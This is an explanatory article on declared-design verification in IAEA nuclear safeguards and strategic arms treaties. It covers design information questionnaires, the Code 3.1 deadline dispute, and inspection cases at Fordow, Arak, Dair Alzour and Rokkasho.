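# Declared-design verification in nuclear safeguards and strategic arms treaties

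## What it means to check a declared design

Declared-design verification is a way to check whether a state is keeping an agreement. The state formally describes how it has built a facility, weapon or computer system, and what it is for. Other states, or an inspectorate acting for them, then compare the real object with the description. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long used this method to check the design of civilian nuclear plants. The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) also used it for many years to distinguish bombers and missile launchers that could deliver nuclear weapons from those that could not.

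People who work on artificial intelligence are now interested in both records, because a government that accepted limits on AI might have to show others what its chips, data centres and models can do. In *Trust but Quantify*, for example, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) compared 31 arms control agreements, partly to see what AI governance could borrow from them. Nearly all the practical experience still comes from nuclear verification, as does most of the vocabulary.

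### Counting, bookkeeping and design

Some verification is just counting. Under New START, the last of the US–Russian treaties, inspectors could pick one missile at a base on short notice and count its re-entry vehicles, each of which holds a single warhead. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the host could cover the vehicles as long as their number stayed evident. Ifft, in a Deep Cuts working paper, credits the two countries with high confidence in their counts of deployed missiles, launchers, warheads and heavy bombers.

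Nuclear plants need bookkeeping because much of their uranium and plutonium is powder, liquid or gas. The operator starts from a measured inventory, adds what arrived and subtracts what left to calculate how much material should be there. Someone then measures the actual amount. The difference is called "material unaccounted for", and the IAEA has to state it for each accounting area, along with the limits of accuracy.

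Checking a design means asking what an object can do, regardless of what it is doing when inspectors visit. Inspectors can account for all the declared material and find the records in order without answering that question. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA gives the example of an operator who puts undeclared uranium targets into a safeguarded reactor, irradiates them to make plutonium, and removes them. All the declared fuel is present, and the ledger shows no loss because the targets were never recorded in it.

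A heavy bomber can carry 16 to 20 nuclear weapons, but neither side normally kept them on the aircraft, so inspectors would have found none to count. New START's negotiators settled on an arbitrary figure of one warhead per bomber. A nuclear bomber differed from a conventional one in its design, which allowed it to carry and release nuclear weapons.

Nuclear material accounting depends on design information because the IAEA uses a plant's declared layout to decide where to draw accounting boundaries and where to measure. An inspector who reads a meter on a declared pipe learns nothing about a second pipe that the drawings leave out. The agency records inspections separately from design information verifications, which are visits that compare a facility with its declared design. Hiroshima for Peace reports 2,262 inspections and 676 design information verifications for July 2021 to June 2022.

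### The agreements

President Eisenhower proposed an atomic energy agency to the United Nations in 1953, and the IAEA was founded in 1957. Most of its present inspection work comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. Every party except the five recognised nuclear-weapon states must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which puts all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities under IAEA verification. The template for these agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). At the end of 2024, 137 states had such an agreement plus an additional protocol, which widens the agency's access, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Another 47 had only the agreement, and four had neither. The inspectorate is small for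 the job, with roughly 270 people according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards*. Much of the monitoring relies on equipment. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 1,400 cameras and more than 24,000 verified seals for 2025.

The bomber and launcher checks come from a series of treaties between Washington and Moscow. They signed SALT II in 1979. The United States never ratified it, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but each side pledged to keep to its terms as long as the other did, an arrangement that lasted until the mid-1980s. START I was signed in 1991, entered into force in 1994 and expired in December 2009. START II, signed in 1993, would have made deeper cuts but never took effect, and the parties abandoned it in 2002. SORT, signed that year, set a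 range for warhead numbers and had no explicit verification provisions. New START entered into force in February 2011. Russia suspended its implementation in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Nothing had replaced it by April, when *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the field.

The negotiators of strategic arms treaties mostly limited missiles, launchers and bombers, not stored warheads, because they reasoned that a warhead in storage cannot take part in a surprise first strike. This made design important, because a party that wanted to keep a bomber for conventional missions without counting it toward the treaty limits had to show that the aircraft could no longer carry out nuclear missions.

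### From declaration to dispute

Under a safeguards agreement, the state first submits a design information questionnaire, an IAEA form that describes a facility's purpose, capacity and location, the layout of important equipment, the route nuclear material takes through the plant, and the accounting procedures. Agency staff review the form to check that it contains the information they need and to list the equipment the plant cannot run without. Inspectors may then visit the site to compare it with the declaration, and they can return to check again. The state must report any modification relevant to safeguards early enough for the agency to adjust its procedures. The agency also re-examines the design when operating conditions or its own techniques change.

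The 1972 template gives the agency fairly strong powers to deal with discrepancies. The agency can ask for clarification and, if the answers are inadequate, carry out a special inspection, which may cover places and information closed to routine inspectors. Its Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, can demand urgent action from the state even during a dispute procedure. The Board can also report a state to the UN Security Council if it finds that the agency is "not able to verify" that no diversion has occurred, without proof that the state diverted anything. The three-member tribunal that can hear most other disputes over the agreement cannot review that finding.

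The arms treaties took much the same steps between equals. For New START, the Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation (2010), a US State Department office, lists data exchange, notifications, two types of inspection, and exhibitions, at which one party shows the other a weapon or a conversion. The last step was weaker because disputes went to a commission of the two parties, with no board above it. Mayhew and colleagues blame the 2019 collapse of the INF Treaty, a 1987 ban on ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, in no small part on the parties' failure to make full use of such a commission. They advise raising suspicions early and in private, before public accusations harden into policy.

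### Looking from outside and from inside

National technical means are the satellites and other remote sensors a state uses to check a treaty from outside the other party's territory. The parties usually promise not to obstruct them, for instance by hiding things. SALT II relied on these means alone. Yet according to a 1985 study from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, its drafters defined "independently targetable warhead" in meticulous detail but did not define national technical means, and neither side pressed for a definition. Because nobody could inspect an aircraft up close, any feature meant to distinguish one bomber from another had to be visible from a distance.

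Some on-site inspections take place at short notice to check declared data; New START allowed 18 of these a year. Others are scheduled so that inspectors can watch a state destroy or convert an item. Treaties have also provided for permanent monitoring at missile factories and for challenge inspections at sites where there should be no treaty-limited items.

### Correct, complete and in time

An accurate declaration can still mislead by leaving things out, so verifiers distinguish correctness (whether what a state declared is true) from completeness (whether it declared everything it should have). Comparing a building with its drawings tests correctness. It also helps check completeness inside the building, where an inspector might notice an unlisted pipe, but it hardly helps outside the site. In 1991 the IAEA uncovered a clandestine weapons programme in Iraq, after years in which safeguards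 had in practice focused on declared material in declared facilities. The IAEA's Board reaffirmed in 1995 that safeguards should cover both correctness and completeness, and it approved the model additional protocol in 1997.

Even after those reforms, Iran has neither let the IAEA inspect an enrichment plant nor shown it the design plans, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Verification therefore stops at its first step, because inspectors have no declared design to compare with the plant.

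Verification also has to be timely, which means detecting a change before the cheater can benefit from it. The IAEA quantifies this using the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive: 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency estimates how long a state with everything else ready would need to turn various materials into metal weapon components. The table compares those estimates with the U.S. Department of Energy's stated detection goals.

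| Starting material | Time to make metal components | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 3–12 months | 12 months |

By these estimates, a state that took plutonium metal the day after an inspection could finish making weapon components well before the next monthly inspection. The estimates leave out transport and final assembly, which would add some time, but for metal the system still relies heavily on the state's fear of being discovered soon afterwards.

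Arms control has a rougher version of the same standard. The Arms Control Association, in a brief defending New START's verification, wants enough time to respond if the other side breaks the limits. The Heritage Foundation, in its critical assessment *Verification and the New START Treaty*, asks whether the injured party could deny a violator the benefits and restore its earlier security. Either way, the answer depends on the size of the violation. Mayhew and colleagues note that hiding a tenth of 4,000 warheads matters much less than hiding a tenth of 100, so checks may have to become more intrusive as arsenals shrink.

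### When a feature is good evidence

Checking a declared design helps only if what a verifier can see bears on what the object can do. A declared feature is good evidence of function when the object cannot perform the function without it, an outsider can see it, and changing it is slow, costly or visible.

SALT II's negotiators wanted a functionally related observable difference, meaning a visible feature on which a bomber's mission depends. A white stripe painted on every bomber assigned to conventional missions would not qualify. Satellites could see it, but it would not affect what the aircraft can carry, and a ground crew could paint it out in an afternoon. The mission might depend on wiring deep inside the fuselage, but satellites could not see it. An external rack is visible and necessary, but if mechanics can bolt it on overnight, its absence one morning proves little about the next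 day. The feature must therefore also take long to change compared with the time between inspections. Six months is long enough if inspectors come every month, but not if they come every other year.

Inspectors can also infer more from the absence of a feature than from its presence. If a mission needs a certain feature, an object without it cannot perform the mission, but an object with it may be innocent. A War on the Rocks article gives the example of a fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. The article borrows two criteria from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe: how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian use, and how deeply a technology is integrated into ordinary industry. Biotechnology is hard to distinguish and deeply integrated, which helps to explain why the Biological Weapons Convention has no standing inspection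 regime, although disputes over trade secrets, biodefence and export controls also contributed to the failure of negotiations. Computing clusters for frontier AI fall somewhere in between. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) starts from the observation that almost all technology has both military and civilian uses. It argues that dual use makes arms control difficult because of how it affects the information available to states, but does not by itself rule out an agreement.

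### What disclosure buys and what it costs

States accept these checks because they want the other side to accept them, or because they want something that depends on trust. A country under safeguards can buy reactors and fuel from exporters who would otherwise worry about misuse. In an arms treaty, the gain is confidence and deterrence. Edward Warner, who represented the US defence secretary in the New START talks, told senators that each side would know the other could find differences between reports and the facts (*Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). The checks do not provide certainty, and Mayhew and colleagues describe the aim as "sufficient confidence", with each state judging how much is enough.

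Verification costs money and causes disruption. Cost was the main reason Washington and Moscow let START I lapse and negotiated something lighter. Verification also exposes the inspected side, since accurate data on where missiles stand helps both inspectors and anyone planning to hit them. Wan and colleagues scored the intensity of verification out of 100 and ranked START I (58.69) and New START (56.84) highest, which they attribute to both sides having equal incentive and ability to demand rigour. The decimals mean little, because the scorers chose the weights. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, fourth at 48.82, fits their explanation poorly, since it limited and monitored only Iran's programme.

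For civilian plants, the secrets at risk are mostly commercial, and the 1972 template gives them considerable protection. The IAEA may require only the minimum information it needs. A state can ask for a separate accounting area around a sensitive process step, so that inspectors measure what goes in and out. The state can also keep its most sensitive drawings on its own premises, provided that agency staff can read them there more than once.

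## What a state must tell the IAEA about a facility, and when

The rules on design information are in paragraphs 42 to 48 of the IAEA's 1972 template, known as INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 43 lists what the state must describe, and paragraph 46 sets out how the agency uses that information. The agency draws accounting areas, chooses measurement points, sets the timing of inventories and decides where to use seals and cameras. The results go into the Subsidiary Arrangements, a more detailed document that the agency and the state negotiate under the main agreement.

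Paragraph 76 limits routine inspectors to the "strategic points" listed in the Subsidiary Arrangements, so the state's own description of a plant largely determines where inspectors may ordinarily go. If a state leaves a room off the drawings, the agency has no strategic point there and a routine inspector has no right to enter. The main protection against such an omission is design information verification under paragraph 48.

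When a state uses its right under paragraph 8 to keep sensitive drawings on its own premises, IAEA analysts in Vienna have no copy to compare with later photographs of the facility.

The template is vaguer about deadlines. For existing facilities, the state provides design information while it negotiates the Subsidiary Arrangements with the IAEA. For new facilities, paragraph 42 requires the information "as early as possible before nuclear material is introduced" and leaves the time limit to the Subsidiary Arrangements. Paragraph 45 requires advance notice of relevant modifications. According to International Crisis Group, the IAEA said Iran failed to give this notice before a 2023 change at its Fordow plant.

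### The form for an enrichment plant

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need up to 5%, and weapons usually need about 90%. An enrichment plant raises the share by feeding uranium hexafluoride gas through cascades, which are groups of linked centrifuges. The cascades produce a stream of enriched product and a stream of depleted "tails". The plant's design matters a great deal because the same kind of machine can make reactor fuel or bomb material.

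The British version of the form, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Isotopic Enrichment Facilities Design Information Questionnaire* (2026), has 30 questions.

| Questions | What the operator supplies |
|---|---|
| 1–12, general | Name, location, owner, purpose, status, construction dates and working shifts; drawings of fences, stores, laboratories and the routes material takes; maps with nearby roads, railways and rivers |
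| 13–16, process | Flow diagrams with every process stage and every feed, product, tails and waste point; capacity; maximum power use; planned throughput |
| 17–21, material | Chemical form, enrichment range and batch size of feed, product and tails; the highest enrichment the plant can reach from natural uranium; containers; waste; the amount of material inside the equipment in normal running |
| 22, maintenance | Cleaning and decontamination plans, including how staff make sure that vessels are empty |
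| 23–24, protection and safety | Physical protection of the material; safety rules for inspectors |
| 25–28, accounting | Record-keeping, with specimen forms; the method, errors and calibration of every measurement point; features useful for seals and cameras |
| 29–30, closure | Dates and plans for removing material and for removing or disabling essential equipment |

The answer to Question 15 gives the plant's capacity in separative work, a measure of how much isotope sorting it can do in a year. By the standard formula, turning natural uranium into one significant quantity at 90% enrichment takes about 5.4 tonnes of separative work, if the tails keep 0.3% uranium-235. A year's fuel for one large power reactor takes very roughly 100 tonnes, so a plant just big enough to supply that reactor could, in principle, make material for about 18 weapons a year. The agency can work out this upper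 limit from the declared capacity, but not what the state intends. The operator must also give the plant's maximum power use, which is a helpful cross-check because a hall with more centrifuges than declared would probably draw more electricity.

Question 21 covers material inside the equipment, which helps the agency explain differences between what enters a plant and what leaves it. At Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, the agency confirmed that operators fed in 10,412 kg of uranium hexafluoride between November 2008 and October 2009. They took out 814 kg of product and 9,080 kg of tails and other withdrawn material. That left 518 kg, about 5% of the feed. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009), most of it was in cold traps, which freeze gas out of the pipes, and the amount was "not inconsistent" with the declared design.

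Completing the US version of the IAEA's *Design Information Questionnaire* (2020) for enrichment plants takes an estimated 360 hours, or nine working weeks for one person. Inspectors later use the answers as a checklist when they examine the design, according to the reactor version of the questionnaire.

### From 180 days to the decision to build

Code 3.1 of the Subsidiary Arrangements sets the deadline that paragraph 42 leaves open. The 1976 version required design information "normally no later than 180 days" before a facility was due to receive its first nuclear material. The IAEA's Board modified the code in 1992. A state must now send preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build a facility or authorises construction, whichever comes first. It then sends fuller information in stages during design, construction and commissioning.

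According to *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility* (Acton 2009), a practical reason for the change was that 180 days did not give the IAEA enough time to plan safeguards for a new plant. The agency may need to agree on measurement points and install equipment, which is much easier before the concrete sets.

Iraq's clandestine programme, uncovered in 1991, drew attention to a second weakness. Under the old code, a government could lawfully build an entire enrichment plant in secret, provided it meant to report the plant six months before any uranium arrived. If someone found the building site early, the government could answer that the deadline had not passed. Under the modified code, an undeclared construction site is itself a violation, possibly years before there is any material to divert. This rule would hardly have forced Iraq to confess, since a state that means to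 cheat will ignore an early deadline as readily as a late one. According to a footnote quoted in Arms Control Law's *On the scope of IAEA safeguards in Iran* (2013), the IAEA also says the Board has held since 1992 that inspectors must check whether declarations are complete as well as correct.

The new rule did not apply to every state. According to the IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009), more than 60 states were not yet bound by any similar rule in March 2009, because they had an older form of the protocol that relaxes safeguards for countries with very little nuclear material. Another 27 parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty had no comprehensive safeguards agreement in force.

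### Iran's suspension and the Fordow plant

Iran accepted the modified code in a letter of 26 February 2003, shortly after the discovery of its secret plant at Natanz. On 29 March 2007, five days after the UN Security Council passed a new resolution against its nuclear programme, Iran told the agency that it was suspending the modified code and going back to the 180-day rule.

Iran's legal argument, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2007), was that its parliament had never ratified the change. The agency answered that Article 39 of Iran's safeguards agreement does not allow one side to modify the Subsidiary Arrangements alone, and that the agreement has no procedure for suspending them. Acton adds that Iran's parliament had not ratified the original arrangements either, and that Iran had accepted other amendments without a vote as Natanz grew. The ratification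 argument is therefore weak. The legal scholar Dan Joyner raised a more serious objection, that Subsidiary Arrangements may have no binding force at all. Arms Control Wonk's *Acton vs Joyner* (2010) covers the dispute.

The agency's legal adviser found that Iran was acting inconsistently with its Subsidiary Arrangements, but found it "difficult to conclude" that late reporting breached the safeguards agreement itself. Article 42 of that agreement is broadly worded, and the agency had accepted the old deadline as satisfying such wording for some 22 years.

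The adviser was firmer about the unfinished reactor at Arak. Iran had refused to let inspectors check its design, arguing that the reactor was far from receiving nuclear material. But Code 3.1 governs when a state submits design information, and the agency's right to verify that information does not depend on the stage of construction. Refusing access was therefore inconsistent with the safeguards agreement. The refusal also made it harder for the agency to ensure that nobody was building a diversion route into the reactor.

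On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA that it had decided to build a new pilot enrichment plant and that work was under way. Four days later the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran had been building the plant in secret, as Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* recounts. The plant was at Fordow, about 20 km north of Qom. Iran said it wanted a backup in case of a military attack on Natanz.

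Iran reported the plant earlier than the old code required. It planned to start operating the plant in 2011, so it would not have had to tell the agency until about the middle of 2010. President Ahmadinejad called the plant "perfectly legal". Under the modified code, however, Iran was about two years late even by its own chronology, in which its atomic energy organisation received the site in the second half of 2007.

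That date helped Iran's case because it fell after the March suspension. The IAEA had satellite images of construction at the site between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006. Several member states also alleged that design work on the plant had started in 2006. If they were right, Iran broke the modified code while, by its own account, it was still applying it. The images alone do not prove this, because Iran said it had first prepared the site as one of several general-purpose emergency centres. The IAEA did not need to resolve the question to find Iran at fault, because it regarded the suspension as invalid.

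Iran submitted a preliminary questionnaire on 18 October, and inspectors visited on 26 and 27 October. Iran let them into every part of the plant. They found space for 16 cascades with about 3,000 centrifuges in all, none yet installed, and confirmed that the plant matched its declared design. The agency nevertheless told its Board that the declaration of Fordow reduced its confidence that Iran had no other nuclear facilities under construction. A government that had kept one plant secret for years might be keeping another secret, and inspectors could not rule that out by examining Fordow more closely. They asked for the original engineering drawings and for access to the designers, to learn when the project had begun and what it was for.

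In 2010 the Security Council ordered Iran to apply the modified code (IAEA, 2011). Iran did so under the 2015 nuclear deal, then stopped again on 23 February 2021. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran is the only state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force that does not apply the modified code.

On 12 June 2025 Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors have still not seen. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the Israeli and US bombing campaign began that day. In February 2026 the agency offered to examine the design information either at the site or at the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation in Tehran. In November Reuters reported that the agency still did not know the plant's exact location, which is the subject of the form's second question.

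### Syria's building at Dair Alzour

Syria never declared its building at Dair Alzour, in the east of the country. Construction began in 2001 and was nearly complete by 2007, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2011). Israel bombed the site on 6 September 2007. In June 2008 the IAEA's director general told the Board about allegations that the building had been a reactor not yet in operation. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) gives the chronology.

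Iran had disputed which deadline applied, whereas Syria disputed that the building was nuclear at all. If it was not, Syria had no duty to send design information for it. Inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and found particles of processed natural uranium. Syria said these came from the bombs, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports Syria over undeclared reactor*. It also said that it had sought graphite, pumping equipment and barite, a dense mineral, for civilian and non-nuclear purposes. The IAEA (2010) replied that all of these could support the construction of a reactor, and that Syria's account of the barite did not fit other information. Syria stopped cooperating after the visit, so the agency had to work out what the destroyed building had been for without drawings or further access.

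The agency did not conclude until May 2011 that the building was "very likely" a reactor. Nuclear Engineering International reported that on 9 June the Board found Syria in breach for failing to declare the construction and provide design information, and referred the case to the Security Council. An IAEA resolution (2011) cites Code 3.1 and Articles 41 and 42 of Syria's agreement, which cover inventories and design information. The agency could not reach a conclusion about three other suspected locations (IAEA, 2012).

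The IAEA obtained much better evidence after the Assad government fell. Inspectors returned in August 2026, and the agency reported infrastructure "consistent with a nuclear reactor" and about 73 tons of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods (figures from Hürriyet Daily News, *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*). Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the new government has supplied the missing design information, about 25 years after construction began.

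Inspectors could have checked every declared facility in Syria against its questionnaire, found no discrepancy, and still known nothing about Dair Alzour. Member states, above all the United States, supplied the intelligence behind much of the case concerning that site, and also gave the agency extensive information about Fordow.

The additional protocol is the main attempt to narrow this gap. A state that applies it must report on nuclear-related work beyond its declared facilities, such as the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and must let inspectors into a wider range of places. A secret enrichment plant needs thousands of centrifuges, so a state would have to hide the building and also hide or falsify the supply chain.

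Iran applied the protocol provisionally from December 2003 to February 2006. After that, the IAEA no longer received information about centrifuge assembly and component manufacture. In 2009 it could rule out work on reprocessing, the extraction of plutonium from used fuel, at only two Iranian facilities. Iran later resumed applying the protocol, then stopped again in February 2021. The IAEA says it cannot give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared nuclear material or activities until Iran applies the protocol. Even with the protocol in force, inspectors need some reason to ask about a particular place, and a government that left a plant out of its original declaration can also omit it from the longer one the protocol requires.

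## How inspectors compare a facility with its declared design

Once a state has declared a facility, the IAEA examines the design on paper. Its inspectors then keep comparing the design with the building for as long as the plant could handle nuclear material. *Report of the Workshop on Nuclear Facility Design Information Examination and Verification* (Durst, Metcalf et al., 2009) describes the procedure, drawing on a workshop where many participants had been IAEA inspectors or had helped with such visits. Some of the equipment it describes is probably out of date, but the sequence of steps comes from the agency's safeguards manual.

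Enrichment and reprocessing plants need far more design verification than research reactors. They can need several design visits a year during construction, which may take a decade or more. In 2007 they made up only 22 of the 949 facilities and other locations where the agency applied safeguards.

### Examination on paper

One IAEA officer is responsible for each facility. The officer checks the state's questionnaire for inconsistencies with the agency's other information, including engineering drawings, test data, photographs and magazine articles. For example, if the tanks on a layout drawing could hold several times the declared throughput, the officer would ask why. The officer sends questions to the operator through the national authority.

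The officer then writes a verification plan, which sets out what inspectors should check in each phase of the plant's life. The manual has 16 codes for these checks. They cover matters such as siting, process equipment, accounting records, utilities and any openings in the walls around nuclear material. Utilities matter because power and cooling limit how much a plant can process.

During the same examination, the officer draws up the essential equipment list, which names the equipment, systems and structures a facility needs for its declared operation. At an enrichment plant, it would include the centrifuges and the stations where operators feed in and withdraw gas, but not the canteen. Inspectors use the list as a baseline for judging later changes.

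In February 2023, builders were working on every floor of Iran's unfinished reactor at Arak, but inspectors saw no further progress in installing essential equipment, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023). The reactor was therefore hardly any closer to running. A list of essential equipment helps only if someone maintains it, and Durst and colleagues recommended that the agency update its lists.

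### Diversion paths

A diversion path is a way for an operator to take nuclear material out of declared use, or to make material the state has not declared. Inspectors work these paths out from the design. They trace the declared route of the material through the drawings and mark every place where someone could remove, add or redirect it, such as a hatch, a waste pipe or a connecting corridor. For each place they consider how much material could pass, how quickly, and what the operator would have to alter or falsify to hide it. They then choose a measure to cover the path. At an enrichment plant, the main paths look roughly like this:

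| Path | What the operator would do | Where the checks go |
|---|---|---|
| Remove declared product | Take a cylinder from the store, or swap its contents | Scales and sampling for cylinders; seals and cameras in the store |
| Enrich undeclared uranium | Connect extra feed cylinders and keep the product off the books | Cameras at the feed and withdrawal stations; visits at short notice |
| Enrich beyond the declared level | Reconnect cascades, or feed the product back in | Visual checks of pipework; enrichment monitors on pipes; swipe samples |

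Weighing declared cylinders does little against undeclared feed, so the agency also needs to know where an operator could physically connect a cylinder.

Plutonium can leave a reprocessing plant in the product, in recycled scrap, or in several grades of radioactive waste, and each stream needs instruments. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wants to detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium within a month, with 95% confidence. Japan's Rokkasho plant was designed to separate about 8 tonnes a year, or about 670 kg a month, so 8 kg would be little more than 1% of a month's output. Measurements alone can hardly guarantee that inspectors would detect such a loss, so the agency also has to be confident that the building has no exit it does not know about.

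### Rokkasho, checked while it was built

Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, the operator, first discussed the plant with the IAEA in the late 1980s. Inspectors began reviewing the drawings in the mid-1990s at the company's Tokyo office. The drawings stayed there on a secured computer, inside an enclosure sealed by both the Japanese authorities and the IAEA. At this stage inspectors checked whether the drawings were consistent with the plant's declared function and capacity. They also looked for routes by which someone could remove material, especially around the used-fuel pond and the area where the process begins.

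Construction started in 1996. Many of the process buildings have up to four basement levels. Inspectors checked the depth of the excavations before the builders poured the concrete, because a hidden fifth level would have been fairly easy to spot in an open pit and very hard to find afterwards. Inspectors visited about every three months at first, then monthly once the builders began installing pipes and vessels.

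Until 2002, inspectors used tape measures, laser distance meters, Polaroid cameras and sketch pads. Durst and colleagues consider these tools reasonably effective for the early stages, when inspectors mainly checked large architectural features. The tools were much less suitable for process cells, which are thick-walled rooms packed with tanks and pipes. People can no longer enter these rooms once the plant handles radioactive solutions.

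The agency therefore turned to a laser scanner that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had adapted for design checks. The scanner sweeps an infrared beam around a room, times the reflections and builds a three-dimensional model, usually in under five minutes, with dimensions accurate to about a millimetre. If inspectors scan the same room later, software highlights anything that has moved by roughly a centimetre or more.

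The software compares one scan with another, so it cannot show that the first scan matched the declaration. Inspectors at Rokkasho still had to check vessel dimensions and pipe routes by hand against the engineering drawings, which many of them had not been trained to read.

The scanner's beam cannot pass through solid objects, so a crowded cell needed scans from several corners. Inspectors struggled to merge the images if they had not noted exactly where the scanner stood. Construction went on around the clock, and scaffolding and tarpaulins often blocked the view. The company helped by setting up a team to coordinate visits and by lending the IAEA an expert in Vienna at no charge.

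The scans were also sensitive because they showed proprietary equipment in almost photographic detail. The Japanese authorities and the operator watched to make sure that inspectors did not take the hard disk back to Vienna, and inspectors did the comparison in their office at the plant. Durst and colleagues thought this concern might limit the scanner's use elsewhere. A shortage of scanners and trained inspectors also limited its use. In 2009 the agency had three scanners, one of them permanently at Rokkasho, and a new one cost $150,000 to $200,000. About 40 of its 250 inspectors had learned to use the device, and as many as ten of those had left.

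### From commissioning to closure

The scanner shows the outside of a tank. During commissioning, inspectors used cameras and sketches to record what was inside, and watched the operator calibrate the instruments that measure the level and density of the liquid. Calibration produces curves that convert instrument readings into volumes. Every later plutonium balance depends on these curves, and an error that favours the operator could hide a steady loss for years. The operator recalibrates every year, but access is much harder once the plant is radioactive, so the original calibration matters most.

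Inspectors re-verify the design of an operating plant at least once a year, usually during the annual physical inventory. Under the manual, each periodic check is partial, covering a limited number of objectives that inspectors select from the verification plan. Confidence builds up over several visits. A change of capacity, or a move from one phase of the plant's life to another, can trigger an extra check.

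The agency's right to verify the design continues after production stops. It ends only when the facility is "decommissioned for safeguards purposes", which in practice means that its essential equipment has been removed or no longer works. An empty hall with its utilities intact does not meet that standard. Iran dismantled one wing of its Fordow enrichment plant under the 2015 nuclear deal, but by November 2022 it had started fitting it out again. At Arak, Iran removed and disabled the vessel that would have held the reactor core, which is harder to undo.

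### Two cascades at Fordow

By 2022 inspectors had regular access to Fordow, a plant that Iran had once built in secret. Its machines included two cascades, each with 166 IR-6 centrifuges, an advanced Iranian model. Iran had run the cascades separately, and the plant's output had not exceeded 20% uranium-235. On 20 November 2022 Iran sent the IAEA an updated questionnaire, which said the two cascades would be connected to turn 5% feed into 60% product. Two days later, inspectors confirmed that Iran was operating them this way. Iran had tripled the enrichment level by adding new connections, without changing the building or the centrifuges.

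Uranium enriched to 60% has already had about 97% of the separative work needed to reach weapons-grade 90%, by the standard formula with 0.3% tails. The agency told Iran on 25 November that it would inspect Fordow more often and more intensively.

One of the cascades had modified sub-headers, pipes that made its configuration easier to change. Inspectors made an unannounced visit on 16 January 2023, and later that day Iran changed how the two cascades were connected without telling the IAEA. Inspectors noticed the change at their next unannounced visit, on 21 January. The feed was still enriched to 5% and the intended product to 60%, but the IAEA reported on 1 February that the connections were "substantially different" from the declared ones. The 60% product now came out of the cascade with the modified sub-headers instead of the other one.

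On 22 January inspectors took environmental samples at Fordow by wiping surfaces with a cloth at the point where the plant samples its product. A laboratory then measured the isotopes in individual microscopic particles. The particles contained up to 83.7% uranium-235, far above anything Iran had declared at Fordow.

Iran replied on 20 February that "unintended fluctuations in enrichment levels" might have occurred when it started 60% production in November, or while it was replacing a feed cylinder. This is plausible. Gas in a cascade can briefly exceed its normal enrichment when the flow changes, and a particle shows only that some gas reached a given level, not how much or when. On 26 February the agency sampled the cylinder that had been collecting the product since November, and found that the uranium in it was enriched to no more than 60%.

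After several meetings and a review of Iran's operating data, the IAEA wrote on 30 March that the information was "not inconsistent" with Iran's explanation and that it had no further questions at that stage. It had found no sign that Iran was accumulating material enriched above 60%. The IAEA (2023) reported that it had to evaluate the next annual inventory before it could confirm that no material had been diverted, and that this evaluation was still under way in late May.

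The undeclared reconnection was a separate matter, and the agency was firmer about it. In a letter of 23 January, it told Iran that failing to declare the change beforehand was inconsistent with Article 45 of its safeguards agreement. Iran then supplied an updated questionnaire, which the first report dates to 25 January and the later ones to 25 February. Inspectors verified the new arrangement, and Iran kept using it. The safeguards agreement does not forbid 60% enrichment, so Iran could comply by correcting the declaration without undoing the reconnection. Neither of the agency's February reports explains why Iran did not declare the change beforehand. The timing looks suspicious because Iran made the change just after inspectors had left, but Iran also left it in place where they could find it.

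The evidence does not establish that the new piping produced the 83.7% particles. Iran suggested two causes, neither of which was the new piping, and the particles do not show when they were produced. The declared change in November is better evidence of how much piping matters, because it raised the enrichment of the plant's product from 20% to 60% without any new centrifuges.

The IAEA cited the episode as proof that it can detect such changes in time, and in this case the production figures support that. By 13 February, Fordow had made 19.2 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to up to 60% in about twelve weeks, containing nearly 8 kg of uranium-235. At that rate, it would have produced about half a kilogram of uranium-235 in the five days between the two visits, or 2% of a significant quantity. But inspectors were visiting often because the agency had stepped up its checks two months earlier.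 The annual inventory did not begin until the end of April, so a yearly design check might have missed the change for more than three months.

### Design checks in Iran since June 2025

The agency stopped its work in Iran when Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, and withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. In July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. A September agreement in Cairo set out procedures for resuming inspections. In November the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that Iran had allowed inspections and design information verifications at almost all the undamaged facilities in Tehran, as reported in IMNA's *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran*.

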